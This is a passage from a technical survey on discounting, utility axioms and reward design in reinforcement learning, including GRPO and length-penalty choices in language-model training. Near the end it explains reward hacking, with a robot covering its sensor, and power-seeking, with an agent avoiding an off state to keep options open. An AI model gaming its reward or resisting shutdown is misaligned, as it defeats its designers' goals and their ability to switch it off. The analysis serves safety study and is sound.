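To prove this, we set $B$ to the empty history. The condition becomes $u(x \cdot A) - u(x) = \gamma(x)u(A)$, and $u(x)$ serves as the reward $r(x)$. For the converse, we subtract the utilities of two histories that start with the same step, and $r(x)$ cancels.

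The discount in this theorem can differ from step to step. A constant discount below 1 gives ordinary discounting, a constant 1 gives total or average reward, and a discount of 0 marks the end of an episode.

### Reasons to reject a condition

Under Temporal γ-Indifference, the past can't reverse which continuation is better. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, call such preferences memoryless. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the four axioms, being memoryless is equivalent to their Temporal γ-Indifference condition with $\gamma(x)$ allowed to be any non-negative number.

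Reasonable preferences can break this rule. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same dish two evenings running. A person may also want a predictable total. Suppose an agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, with equal probability, and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of exactly 1. Anyone who subtracts more than twice the variance from the mean prefers the second policy, in which the choice depends on the first reward.

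As with the remaining target for CVaR, the usual remedy is to enlarge the state, here with yesterday's dinner or the first payment.

People may also reject one of the original four axioms. Suppose a designer wants the highest reward subject to an average safety margin of at least zero:

| Option | Reward | Safety margin | Half-and-half with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | reward 0.5, margin 0.5 |
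| B | 3 | −1 | reward 1.5, margin 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | |

On its own, B breaks the constraint, so the designer prefers A. After mixing with C, both options satisfy the constraint and the one with B has the higher reward, so the designer prefers that one, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues object that a constraint like this makes the right action depend on branches that never happened, much as CVaR did in the two-stage example.

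A designer who gives safety absolute priority rejects the continuity axiom, because no chance of extra reward, however large, makes up for a small loss of safety. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for MDPs with such ordered priorities.

### A discount that depends on the situation

Koopmans gave the first axiomatic account of discounted utility in 1960, for streams of outcomes without uncertainty. His stationarity condition requires that if two streams begin with the same outcome, deleting it and moving the rest one period earlier does not change which stream is better. Suppose the utility of a stream is also a weighted sum, with weights $w_0, w_1, w_2, \ldots$ for successive periods. Stationarity then requires $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ to rank streams exactly as $w_0, w_1, \ldots$ do. Each weight must therefore be the same fraction γ of the one before.

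Pitis starts from uncertain outcomes and doesn't assume a fixed set of weights. His counterpart to stationarity is dynamic consistency, under which an agent ranks its later policies in the same way just before and just after taking an action. Together with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a condition that ignores actions the agent could never take, this gives

$$U(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s', \Pi)\big],$$

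where $a\Pi$ means taking action $a$ and then following policy $\Pi$. The discount $\Gamma$ can depend on the state and the action.

He uses an example to prove that a constant discount is less general. An agent walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The table compares the utilities that Pitis assigns with the values in an MDP at γ = 0.9, with rewards chosen to match the first five rows:

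| Plan | Assigned utility | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| From middle, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| From middle, walk one step, then jump | 70 | 70 |
| From high, jump to middle, then to low | 70 | 70 |
| From high, walk one step, then do the same | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |

The last two rows are in the wrong order, and no other constant γ below 1 would fix this. One step along the high path, followed by a plan worth 70, is worth 60, so the reward for that step must be $60 - 70\gamma$. Similarly, the reward for a step along the middle path must be $70 - 80\gamma$, which is $10(1-\gamma)$ more. Staying on the middle path forever is therefore worth 10 more than staying on the high path, whatever the value of γ. A variable discount can fit all seven utilities, for example with $\Gamma = 0.5$ for steps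 along the high path, 0.875 for steps along the middle path and 0.9 for everything else.

Pitis's example shows that these preferences are consistent. It doesn't show that they are common, because he doesn't explain why anyone would hold them. He also proves that for any constant γ below 1, some reward function gives the optimal policy its correct utility from every state. An MDP with a constant γ is therefore good enough for an agent that finds the optimal policy. An agent that doesn't find it may have to choose between two suboptimal plans, which the MDP can rank wrongly.

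Unlike Bowling and colleagues, Pitis allows $\Gamma$ to exceed 1 as long as discounting prevails in the long run. Suppose each step along the high path earns 25 with $\Gamma = 1.2$, but half the time the agent trips and slides to the middle path, where its best plan is worth 80. The utility of trying to stay on the high path then satisfies $U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 40)$, which gives a finite 182.5, because the agent is certain to trip eventually.

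### Preferences that reverse as time passes

Hyperbolic discounting, here with a weight of $1/(1+d)$ for a delay of $d$ days, is a common model of how people value delayed rewards. Suppose someone can have 10 on day 10 or 15 on day 12:

| Judged on | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 12 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.91 | 1.15 | wait for 15 |
| Day 5 | 1.67 | 1.88 | wait for 15 |
| Day 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | tie |
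| Day 8 | 3.33 | 3 | take 10 |
| Day 10 | 10 | 5 | take 10 |

With geometric discounting, the comparison is between 10 and $15\gamma^2$ every day, so the choice never changes. Hyperbolic discounting violates Temporal γ-Indifference, because adding ten uneventful days before both options reverses their order. Lattimore and Hutter cite evidence that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 once it is available immediately.

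The economist Robert Strotz analysed such reversals in 1955. A person who doesn't foresee the change plans on day 0 to wait for the 15, but then takes the 10 on day 10. Someone who does foresee it has a reason to commit in advance. On day 0, any reward above 11.82 on day 12 beats 10 on day 10, so this person would give up as much as 3.18 of the 15 to make the plan binding. If commitment is impossible, the best option is to choose among the plans that the later self will carry out.

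Lattimore and Hutter treat this last case as a game in which the agent at each time step is a separate player. They prove that there is always a plan from which no player wants to deviate, but there may be several. In their example, an agent that counts only the present step and the next can stop at step 1 for a reward of 1/2, at step 2 for 2/3, at step 3 for 3/4, and so on. If it doesn't foresee its own behaviour, it waits forever, like the rolling-horizon taxi that never got its upgrade. If it does foresee it, it should wait only if it expects to stop at the next step. The agent could therefore plan to stop at odd steps, which earns 1/2, or at even steps, which earns 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter regard this ambiguity as another reason to use discounts that don't cause reversals.

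They also work out which discounts those are. Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that the agent at time $k$ gives to a reward at time $t$. The agent never changes its plans, in any environment, if and only if for each $k$ there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

The ratio between the weights of any two future dates must stay the same as time passes. If it changes, the agent will reverse some choices between rewards on those dates. In the table above, day 10 counts for 1.18 times as much as day 12 when judged from day 0, and 3 times as much when judged on day 10. The later reward is 1.5 times the earlier one, so the agent prefers the later reward on day 0 and the earlier one on day 10.

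If the weights depend only on the delay, only geometric discounting meets the condition, as Strotz showed. But weights can also depend on the date. Suppose the agent gives day $t$, counted from day 0, a weight of $1/(1+t)$ whatever the current day is. It still prefers 15 on day 12 when day 10 arrives. Giving every reward up to a fixed date a weight of 1 is also consistent.

Weights of $1/t^2$, where $t$ is the agent's age, are consistent and make the agent more far-sighted as it ages. About half of the remaining weight lies within the next 100 steps at age 100, and within the next 1,000 steps at age 1,000. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends a consistent discount with a growing horizon for this reason. The theory for such discounts is less complete than for geometric ones. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) extends its results to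 consistent discounts that shrink faster than some geometric sequence, which excludes $1/t^2$.

Small inconsistencies in an agent's discount weights cause little loss. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss by the sum of the differences between the weights the agent uses at successive times, so rounding errors in a geometric discount can't cause large reversals.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

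In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider tasks that a designer specifies as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

Suppose a robot walks back and forth between two corridors and can keep left or right in each. The designer doesn't mind which side it chooses, but wants it to use the same side in both. Which corridor comes next doesn't depend on the side. A policy's value is therefore a contribution from the first corridor plus a contribution from the second. Call these $a_L$ or $a_R$ and $b_L$ or $b_R$:

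| Policy | Value | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | $a_L + b_L$ | yes |
| Right, right | $a_R + b_R$ | yes |
| Left, right | $a_L + b_R$ | no |
| Right, left | $a_R + b_L$ | no |

The two acceptable values add up to $a_L + a_R + b_L + b_R$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both be better than both unacceptable ones, because their values would then have a higher sum. The discount factor affects only the size of each contribution, so changing it doesn't help. Abel and colleagues give the reverse example, in which the agent must take different actions in the two states. If the state included the side the robot used last, a penalty for switching sides would solve the problem.

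In a known, finite environment, a designer can check whether a task is expressible. Abel and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm, based on linear programming, that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets were inexpressible, and the share of inexpressible sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also show that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward function expresses it in both.

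A designer who wants just one deterministic policy can make it optimal by giving a reward of 1 for the action it takes in each state and 0 for any other. But Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that making the desired policy optimal is not enough. Agents rarely find the optimal policy in complex environments, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies correctly.

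By that standard, they prove that a single reward function can replace several only if the designer ranks policies by a weighted sum of their separate returns. For example, suppose a taxi company wants to maximise service to whichever of two districts gets less. Serving only the north scores (4, 0), serving only the south scores (0, 4), and dividing the time equally scores (2, 2). The company prefers (2, 2), but any weighted sum gives it the average of the other two policies' totals, so it can't beat both.

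Their result on risk is that, when γ is at least 0.5, two reward functions that rank all trajectories in the same order have returns that differ only by rescaling and shifting. A designer therefore can't make an ordinary agent risk-averse by finding new rewards whose return is a concave function of the old return. The result covers all sequences of states and actions, including those that a particular environment makes impossible. In a known environment where every run ends, the designer could sometimes give the transformed return as a reward at the end, but the same rewards could fail in other environments.

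A variable discount allows an exception for exponential utility without ordinary discounting. If $G$ is the total reward after the first step, then

$$1 - e^{-\beta(r+G)} = \big(1 - e^{-\beta r}\big) + e^{-\beta r}\big(1 - e^{-\beta G}\big).$$

This has the form in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, with a reward of $1 - e^{-\beta r}$ and a discount of $e^{-\beta r}$, which lies between 0 and 1 when $r$ isn't negative. This version produces risk aversion by giving the future less weight after a large reward.

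Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start". For any one environment, some ordinary reward function captures this, but writing it down requires knowing every state from which the agent can get back to the start. No single reward function works in all environments, except in trivial cases.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

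Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. The analyst has to assume a discount and a risk attitude, and a wrong assumption changes the inferred rewards.

In the two-loop MDP, an agent with γ = 0.8 goes left for an immediate reward of 1 instead of right for a delayed reward of 2. An analyst who assumes γ = 0.99 concludes that the right loop's reward is below 1.04, since otherwise the agent would have gone right. If the analyst then trains a new agent at γ = 0.99 on the inferred rewards, it also goes left and earns half of what it could. The analyst cannot detect the mistake from the original behaviour because, by Pitis's result, optimal behaviour is compatible with any constant γ below 1 if the analyst can choose the rewards freely.

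Assuming the wrong risk attitude has a similar effect. A risk-averse person may take a sure 10 over a 90% chance of 12. An analyst who assumes risk neutrality infers that the prize of 12 is worth less than 11.11 to this person. An assistant trained on that estimate would choose a certain 11.5 over a certain 12.

Knowing the right discount function may not be enough to identify the correct optimal policy either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, find that IRL generally can't learn enough about the reward function to do this for agents with hyperbolic and other non-geometric discounting.

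The choice between day 10 and day 12 is an example. Suppose the analyst knows that the person's weights are $1/(1+d)$ but not the size of the later reward, and sees the person take 10 on day 10. This shows only that the later reward is below 30. From day 0, waiting is the better plan if the later reward is above 11.82, so the analyst can't tell from the choice whether the person should have waited by the day-0 ranking. With a known geometric discount, the analyst could tell, because the ranking is the same on day 0 and day 10.

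The analyst also has to decide whether to serve the day-0 or the day-10 ranking. Bowling and colleagues distinguish a person's goals from the behaviour that results from pursuing them, so they could treat taking the 10 as a mistake. An analyst who takes the day-10 choice as the person's real preference would build an assistant that never helps anyone keep a commitment.

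## Discounting, length limits and normalisation in language-model training

Developers who fine-tune a language model with RL must also choose time weights, a stopping point, starting weights and a way to combine uncertain results. They usually use the training library's defaults for most of these.

### A written answer as an episode

In the usual setup, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. Each action adds one token, a word or part of a word. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or reaches a maximum length. A program called a verifier then checks the answer, for example against a known solution, and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1 and that researchers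 rarely try other values.

The expected return is then the probability of a correct answer within the limit, averaged over the training prompts. Each default has a consequence:

| Default | Consequence |
|---|---|
| γ = 1 | A correct answer counts for 1 whether it takes 200 tokens or 4,000 |
| Maximum length | An answer cut off before it reaches the solution counts for 0, like a wrong one |
| Plain average over prompts | A percentage point of success counts the same on an easy prompt as on a hard one |

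Suppose a model can solve a problem with a quick method that takes 200 tokens and succeeds 80% of the time, or a careful method that takes 3,000 tokens and succeeds 82% of the time. With γ = 1 and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the careful method scores higher, although it uses 15 times as many tokens to gain two percentage points. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the careful method scores 0. With the higher limit and γ = 0.9999, the quick method scores 0.78 and the careful one 0.61. The careful method scores higher only if γ is above about 0.999991. A γ of 0.99, which is common elsewhere in RL, would be extreme here because a correct answer after 500 tokens would count for less than 0.01.

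Trainers often set a token limit to save memory and computing time, but giving zero reward to answers cut off at the limit treats it as a real deadline. That is appropriate if the deployed model has the same limit. If users later allow longer answers, training will have discouraged some answers that would have succeeded. The model can learn the deadline without a separate step counter because its state contains every token so far.

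Some trainers use the length limit deliberately to shorten answers. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives no reward to answers above a cut-off and tightens the cut-off over successive rounds, and DAPO, which subtracts a penalty that grows with the overrun. Harsh penalties can shorten answers at the expense of performance. In *ExpThink* (2026), a small model learned to write very short answers when correct but overlong ones received no reward, and its accuracy suffered. Giving such answers a reward of 0.7 instead of 0.5 raised accuracy on most tests by 2 to 7 points but also made responses over 50% longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that with too strong a penalty, the model mostly learned to compress its answers and improved little on the task.

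### Success first, then brevity

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, by Ayoub and colleagues, shortens answers with an ordinary discount. A correct answer that ends at step $\tau$ earns $\gamma^{\tau-1}$, and a wrong one earns 0. Let $p(\pi)$ be the policy's probability of success, $L(\pi)$ the average length of its successful answers, $H$ the maximum length and $\varepsilon = 1-\gamma$. For small ε, $(1-\varepsilon)^{\tau-1}$ is close to $1 - \varepsilon(\tau-1)$, so

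$$J_\gamma(\pi) = p(\pi)\big[1 - \varepsilon\,(L(\pi)-1)\big] + e, \qquad |e| \le \tfrac{1}{2}(H-1)(H-2)\,\varepsilon^2.$$

As γ approaches 1, the probability of success dominates, and length only breaks ties between equally successful policies. The approximation requires a γ very close to 1. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the error is at most about 0.02 at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 0.999 the bound is about 2, which is too loose to be useful because no return can exceed 1.

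Three example policies show both the benefit and the risk:

| Policy | Success | Tokens | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 82% | 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 82% | 600 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Short | 75% | 200 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Without a discount, Long and Medium tie. With a slight discount, Medium scores highest because it is 400 tokens shorter than Long and equally accurate. With a stronger discount, below γ ≈ 0.9998, Short scores highest even though it is less accurate.

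Ayoub and colleagues express this in terms of Blackwell optimality (optimality for every γ sufficiently close to 1) within a restricted class of policies. They prove that any finite class contains a Blackwell-optimal policy, using the same crossing-point argument as for a finite MDP. Every Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest probability of success in the class and, among policies that share this probability, the shortest successful answers on average.

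A network with continuous parameters can represent infinitely many policies, so Ayoub and colleagues apply the result to the deployed model, which always picks its most likely token. There are only finitely many policies of that kind. They also adapt Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound on how close to 1 the discount factor has to be. The bound depends on the number of states, which here is the number of possible token sequences, so it is far too close to 1 to use.

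### The recipe and its results

In practice, they discount only the reward for correctness, and only by the number of reasoning tokens $K$:

$$R = \gamma^{K} r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}}.$$

The second reward encourages the model to mark its reasoning and its final answer with the right tags. Discounting the whole response instead lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out tags that the verifier needed, or shortened the answer itself by dropping zeros from long numbers.

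They also penalise the model for moving too far from a periodically updated copy of itself. Without this penalty, the model can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Because discounted training produces shorter answers, they adjusted the number of answers per prompt where needed so that both methods trained on similar numbers of tokens.

They trained four open models with and without discounting:

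| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
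| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Answers were 13% to 37% shorter in these rows, and accuracy mostly stayed about the same. The larger differences are hard to interpret. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's gain there is fewer than two problems.

For each model and data set, they tried several values of the discount factor γ, kept those whose training accuracy was at least as high as without a discount, and reported the one that gave the shortest answers. This selection ensured that the reported γ did not lower training accuracy. The test results therefore show that a suitable γ existed in each case and that its benefits largely carried over to new problems, but not that any γ near 1 would have worked. In a separate test on a smaller model, lower values of γ reliably shortened answers but could reduce accuracy.

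### Discounting by the turn

A maths answer can often lose a few hundred tokens of reasoning and still be correct, but an agent that has to change several things in an external system has less to cut. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained agents on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps where agents complete tasks through a series of tool calls. After each turn, their method reruns the checks that decide whether the task is complete, and rewards the turn for any increase in the share of checks passed. Completing the whole task earns a further reward of 1.

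They compared γ = 1 with γ = 0.95, applied per turn. The table gives the average share of tasks completed over three training runs:

| Model size (parameters) | γ = 1 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 71.5% | 68.5% |
| 9 billion | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| 35 billion | 78.7% | 65.1% |

The difference for the smallest model is not much larger than the variation between runs, but the differences for the other two are substantial. At 4 billion parameters, the discounted agents took 9% fewer turns than agents trained by a standard undiscounted method, and at 9 billion they took 20% fewer.

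Ma and colleagues call the cause a "length tax". An extra turn that changes nothing delays every later reward by one step, so those rewards count for 5% less at every earlier turn. In groups where every training attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit 92% to 94% of the time. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts at γ = 1, the figure was only 5% to 16%.

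For the 9-billion model, the effect by task difficulty was:

| Tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Success on hard tasks fell by half. Ma and colleagues say that success on easy tasks hardly fell, which is true for the 4-billion-parameter model (93.3% to 92.6%), but the 9-billion-parameter model lost almost seven percentage points on them.

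This is worse than the theory for a single task suggests. If a task takes at least 30 turns, stopping early forfeits the final reward, so the full attempt is still best at any γ above zero. The same network handles every task, so a habit of finishing quickly, learned on easy tasks, probably carries over to hard ones. One variant supports this explanation. It discounted only groups in which every attempt succeeded, and the 9-billion-parameter model's success on hard tasks still fell, from 19.4% to 15.4%. But discounting the other groups as well lowered the model's overall completion rate further, from 73.6% to 68.2%, so carry-over from easy tasks can't be the whole explanation.

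Ayoub and colleagues tuned the discount, but the only discount Ma and colleagues tested was 0.95. This was the default in GiGPO, an earlier training method whose developers had adopted it without testing alternatives. A value closer to 1 might have shortened the runs with little loss in performance. For GiGPO itself, changing γ from 0.95 to 1 raised the completion rate on the largest model from 57.0% to 74.4%.

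### What GRPO optimises

Ayoub and colleagues trained their models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which became well known through the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability.

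Dividing by the standard deviation looks like a technical adjustment, but it changes the objective. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several common algorithms maximise

$$J_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,h(p(x))\,\big],$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of a correct answer to prompt $x$ and $h$ is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm. With plain expected reward, $h(p) = p$.

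We can find GRPO's function in three steps, assuming very large groups:

1. A reward of 0 or 1 with mean $p$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the advantages, which are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct answer and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one.
2. Subtracting the mean reward leaves the expected update unchanged, so before the division it is the gradient $\nabla p$.
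3. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this into

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average success rate $p$. The slope of this function is about 10 at $p = 1\%$ and 2 at $p = 50\%$, so a small improvement in $p$ counts about five times as much on the harder prompt.

This can change which model scores higher. Suppose an update raises one prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% and lowers another's from 50% to 46%. Average success falls from 25.5% to 24%, but GRPO's objective rises because the first prompt's term increases by 0.083 and the second's decreases by 0.080.

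The slope is also about 10 at a success rate of 99%, so GRPO gives as much weight to a small improvement on a prompt the model almost always solves as to one on a prompt it almost always fails.

The effect on training is smaller than these slopes suggest, partly because real groups are small. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, so all their rewards are equal and GRPO learns nothing from them. For groups of eight, Davis and Recht's finite-group formula gives slopes of about 2.6 at a 1% success rate and 1.9 at 50%.

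A model's success rate is also harder to change when it is near 0% or 100%. Suppose each prompt's success rate is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a separate parameter for each prompt. A small change in $z$ then changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. With plain expected reward, the gradient with respect to $z$ is therefore about 25 times as large for the 50% prompt as for the 1% prompt. GRPO with very large groups reduces this ratio to about five.

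Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens any penalty for moving away from a reference model. The standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, is at most one half, so the division at least doubles the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. For a prompt that the reference model solves 10% of the time, Mroueh's equations with a penalty coefficient of 1 give a success rate of about 45%. Without standardisation, the best policy under the same penalty would succeed about 23% of the time.

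Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other $h$ to plain expected reward. With only one prompt, every increasing $h$ gives the same ranking. If the model can reach 100% on every prompt, all choices of $h$ share the same optimum, though they may affect how training reaches it. The choice matters when a limited model has to trade performance on one prompt against performance on another, just as starting weights matter under function approximation.

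### Log-probability and pass-at-k

Other objectives, such as the average of $\log p$, shift more effort to hard prompts. The slope of $\log p$ is $1/p$. Davis and Recht show that a simple form of rejection sampling approximates this objective. The trainer samples several answers, averages the updates from the correct ones and skips the prompt if there are none. With $M$ samples, the slope is $(1-(1-p)^M)/p$, which can't exceed $M$. At a success rate of 1%, the slope is 7.7 with eight samples, compared with 100 for $\log p$. *RL2ML* (2026) gives the same estimator and describes it as unbiased for this truncated objective.

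Another objective is pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. It equals $1-(1-p)^k$, with slope $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. The slopes compare as follows:

| Success rate | Expected reward | GRPO, large groups | Log-probability | Pass-at-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 100 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | less than 0.000001 |

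Pass-at-$k$ provides almost no incentive to improve on prompts that the model can already solve within $k$ attempts. *RSPO* (2025) gives the example of a 50% success rate and $k = 10$. The chance that all ten attempts fail is below one in a thousand, so raising the success rate further adds almost nothing to pass-at-$k$.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects these objectives through the series

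$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Since $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail, the gradient of $\log p$ is the sum over all $k \geq 1$ of the pass-at-$k$ gradient divided by $k$. The gradient of expected reward is only the first term of this sum.

The objectives can disagree about which of two models is better. Suppose model A solves one prompt 95% of the time and another 1% of the time, while model B solves them 40% and 20% of the time:

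| Objective, averaged over both prompts | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.48 | 0.30 | A |
| GRPO, $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 1.45 | 1.15 | A |
| Log-probability | −2.33 | −1.26 | B |
| Pass-at-10 | 0.55 | 0.94 | B |

Model B is more useful when a programmer can run ten candidate programs through a set of tests and keep one that passes, while model A is more useful when users see a single answer and can't check it. Pass-at-k is the expected value of the best of $k$ rewards, so it gives extra weight to good outcomes, much as CVaR gives extra weight to bad ones.

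Training for pass-at-k also changes how much credit each sample gets. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards each of $n$ samples based on the groups of $k$ it could belong to. With $n = 8$, $k = 4$ and one correct sample, the correct sample gets 0.5. Each wrong sample gets 3/7 of that, about 0.21, because three samples drawn at random from the other seven include the correct one with probability 3/7. This smaller reward encourages the model to keep exploring. If five samples are correct, every group of four includes a correct one, so all eight get 0.5 and the rewards no longer favour the correct samples.

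*POPE* (2026) tried pass-at-k training because, under ordinary training, problems that the model can already solve compete with problems it has yet to solve.

### Normalisation and answer length

Even when γ is 1, the way trainers average over tokens may favour some answer lengths over others. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (Chawla, Salvi and Baidya, 2026) gives a common version of GRPO that divides each answer's update by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 then pushes each of its tokens down by 0.01 if it has 100 tokens, but only by 0.001 if it has 1,000. This corrects long wrong answers less per token than short ones, and reinforces short correct answers more than long ones. Ma and colleagues instead average over all the tokens in a batch, which avoids this difference.

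Chawla and colleagues also use the word "discount" for a weight that multiplies each token's update and shrinks as the model's uncertainty accumulates over the answer. The weight doesn't change the reward, so it resembles the outer factor $\gamma^t$ in policy-gradient methods rather than a discount on the return. In one version, they apply the weights only to answers with below-average rewards. On the larger of their two models, all three methods reached a final accuracy of about 85%, with differences well within the margin of error.

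Standardising rewards also changes what an ordinary discount does. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct, with lengths of 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens:

| γ | Rewards | Advantages after standardising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.99999 | 0.998, 0.997, 0.996, 0.995 | 1.3, 0.4, −0.4, −1.3 |
| 0.9999 | 0.980, 0.970, 0.961, 0.951 | 1.3, 0.4, −0.4, −1.3 |

The discount at γ = 0.9999 is ten times as strong as at 0.99999, but when every answer in a group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Even a tiny discount then produces advantages of the usual size in favour of shorter answers, unless the rewards are so close that the small constant added to the denominator weakens the advantages. A trainer who wants only a mild preference for brevity on easy prompts should subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

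## Short-sighted training as a guard against reward hacking

With γ = 1 and a reward that arrives at the end of an episode, training credits every earlier step with the final result. This is useful when the reward measures what the designer wants, but otherwise an agent can gain from early steps that only make later reward easier to get.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward whenever a sensor reports a clean floor. Cleaning earns 0.5 per step on average. The robot could instead spend five steps covering the sensor, earning nothing, and then earn 1 at every step after that. The discounted return is $0.5/(1-\gamma)$ for cleaning and $\gamma^5/(1-\gamma)$ for covering the sensor. Covering the sensor therefore gives the higher return whenever $\gamma^5$ is above one half, which happens when $\gamma$ is above about 0.87.

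A robot with γ = 0.8 would keep cleaning instead of pursuing the hack. But it would not spend five steps fetching a machine that doubles the amount it cleans either, because both options give up the same reward now for the same reward later. A lower discount factor therefore prevents this reward hack only by making the robot worse at its job.

### Discounting and keeping options open

Covering a sensor increases reward only under particular reward functions. Some researchers worry more generally that an agent with a long horizon has reason to stay switched on and keep its options open, whatever its goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this as a claim about optimal policies.

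For a small example, suppose an agent can enter an off state that it can never leave, or a hallway that leads to several rooms. It can stay in any room forever. Every state, including the off state, has its own reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1. If $h$ is the hallway's reward and $m$ is the highest reward among the rooms, the hallway is the better choice when the off state's reward is below

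$$(1-\gamma)\,h + \gamma\, m.$$

The off state's reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probability that the hallway is better equals the average of this expression. With $n$ rooms, this average is $(1-\gamma)/2 + \gamma n/(n+1)$.

| γ | Hallway is better, 2 rooms | Hallway is better, 9 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 86% |
| close to 1 | 67% | 90% |

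At γ = 0 the agent compares only the next two states, so the rooms don't matter. As γ increases, the hallway's several chances of a high reward matter more.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over reward functions, of the best discounted reward per step that the agent can get from the next step on:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s) - R(s)\big].$$

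$V^*(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under the best policy for each reward function. The off state has a power of 0.5, and the hallway has a power of 0.67 with two rooms and 0.9 with nine.

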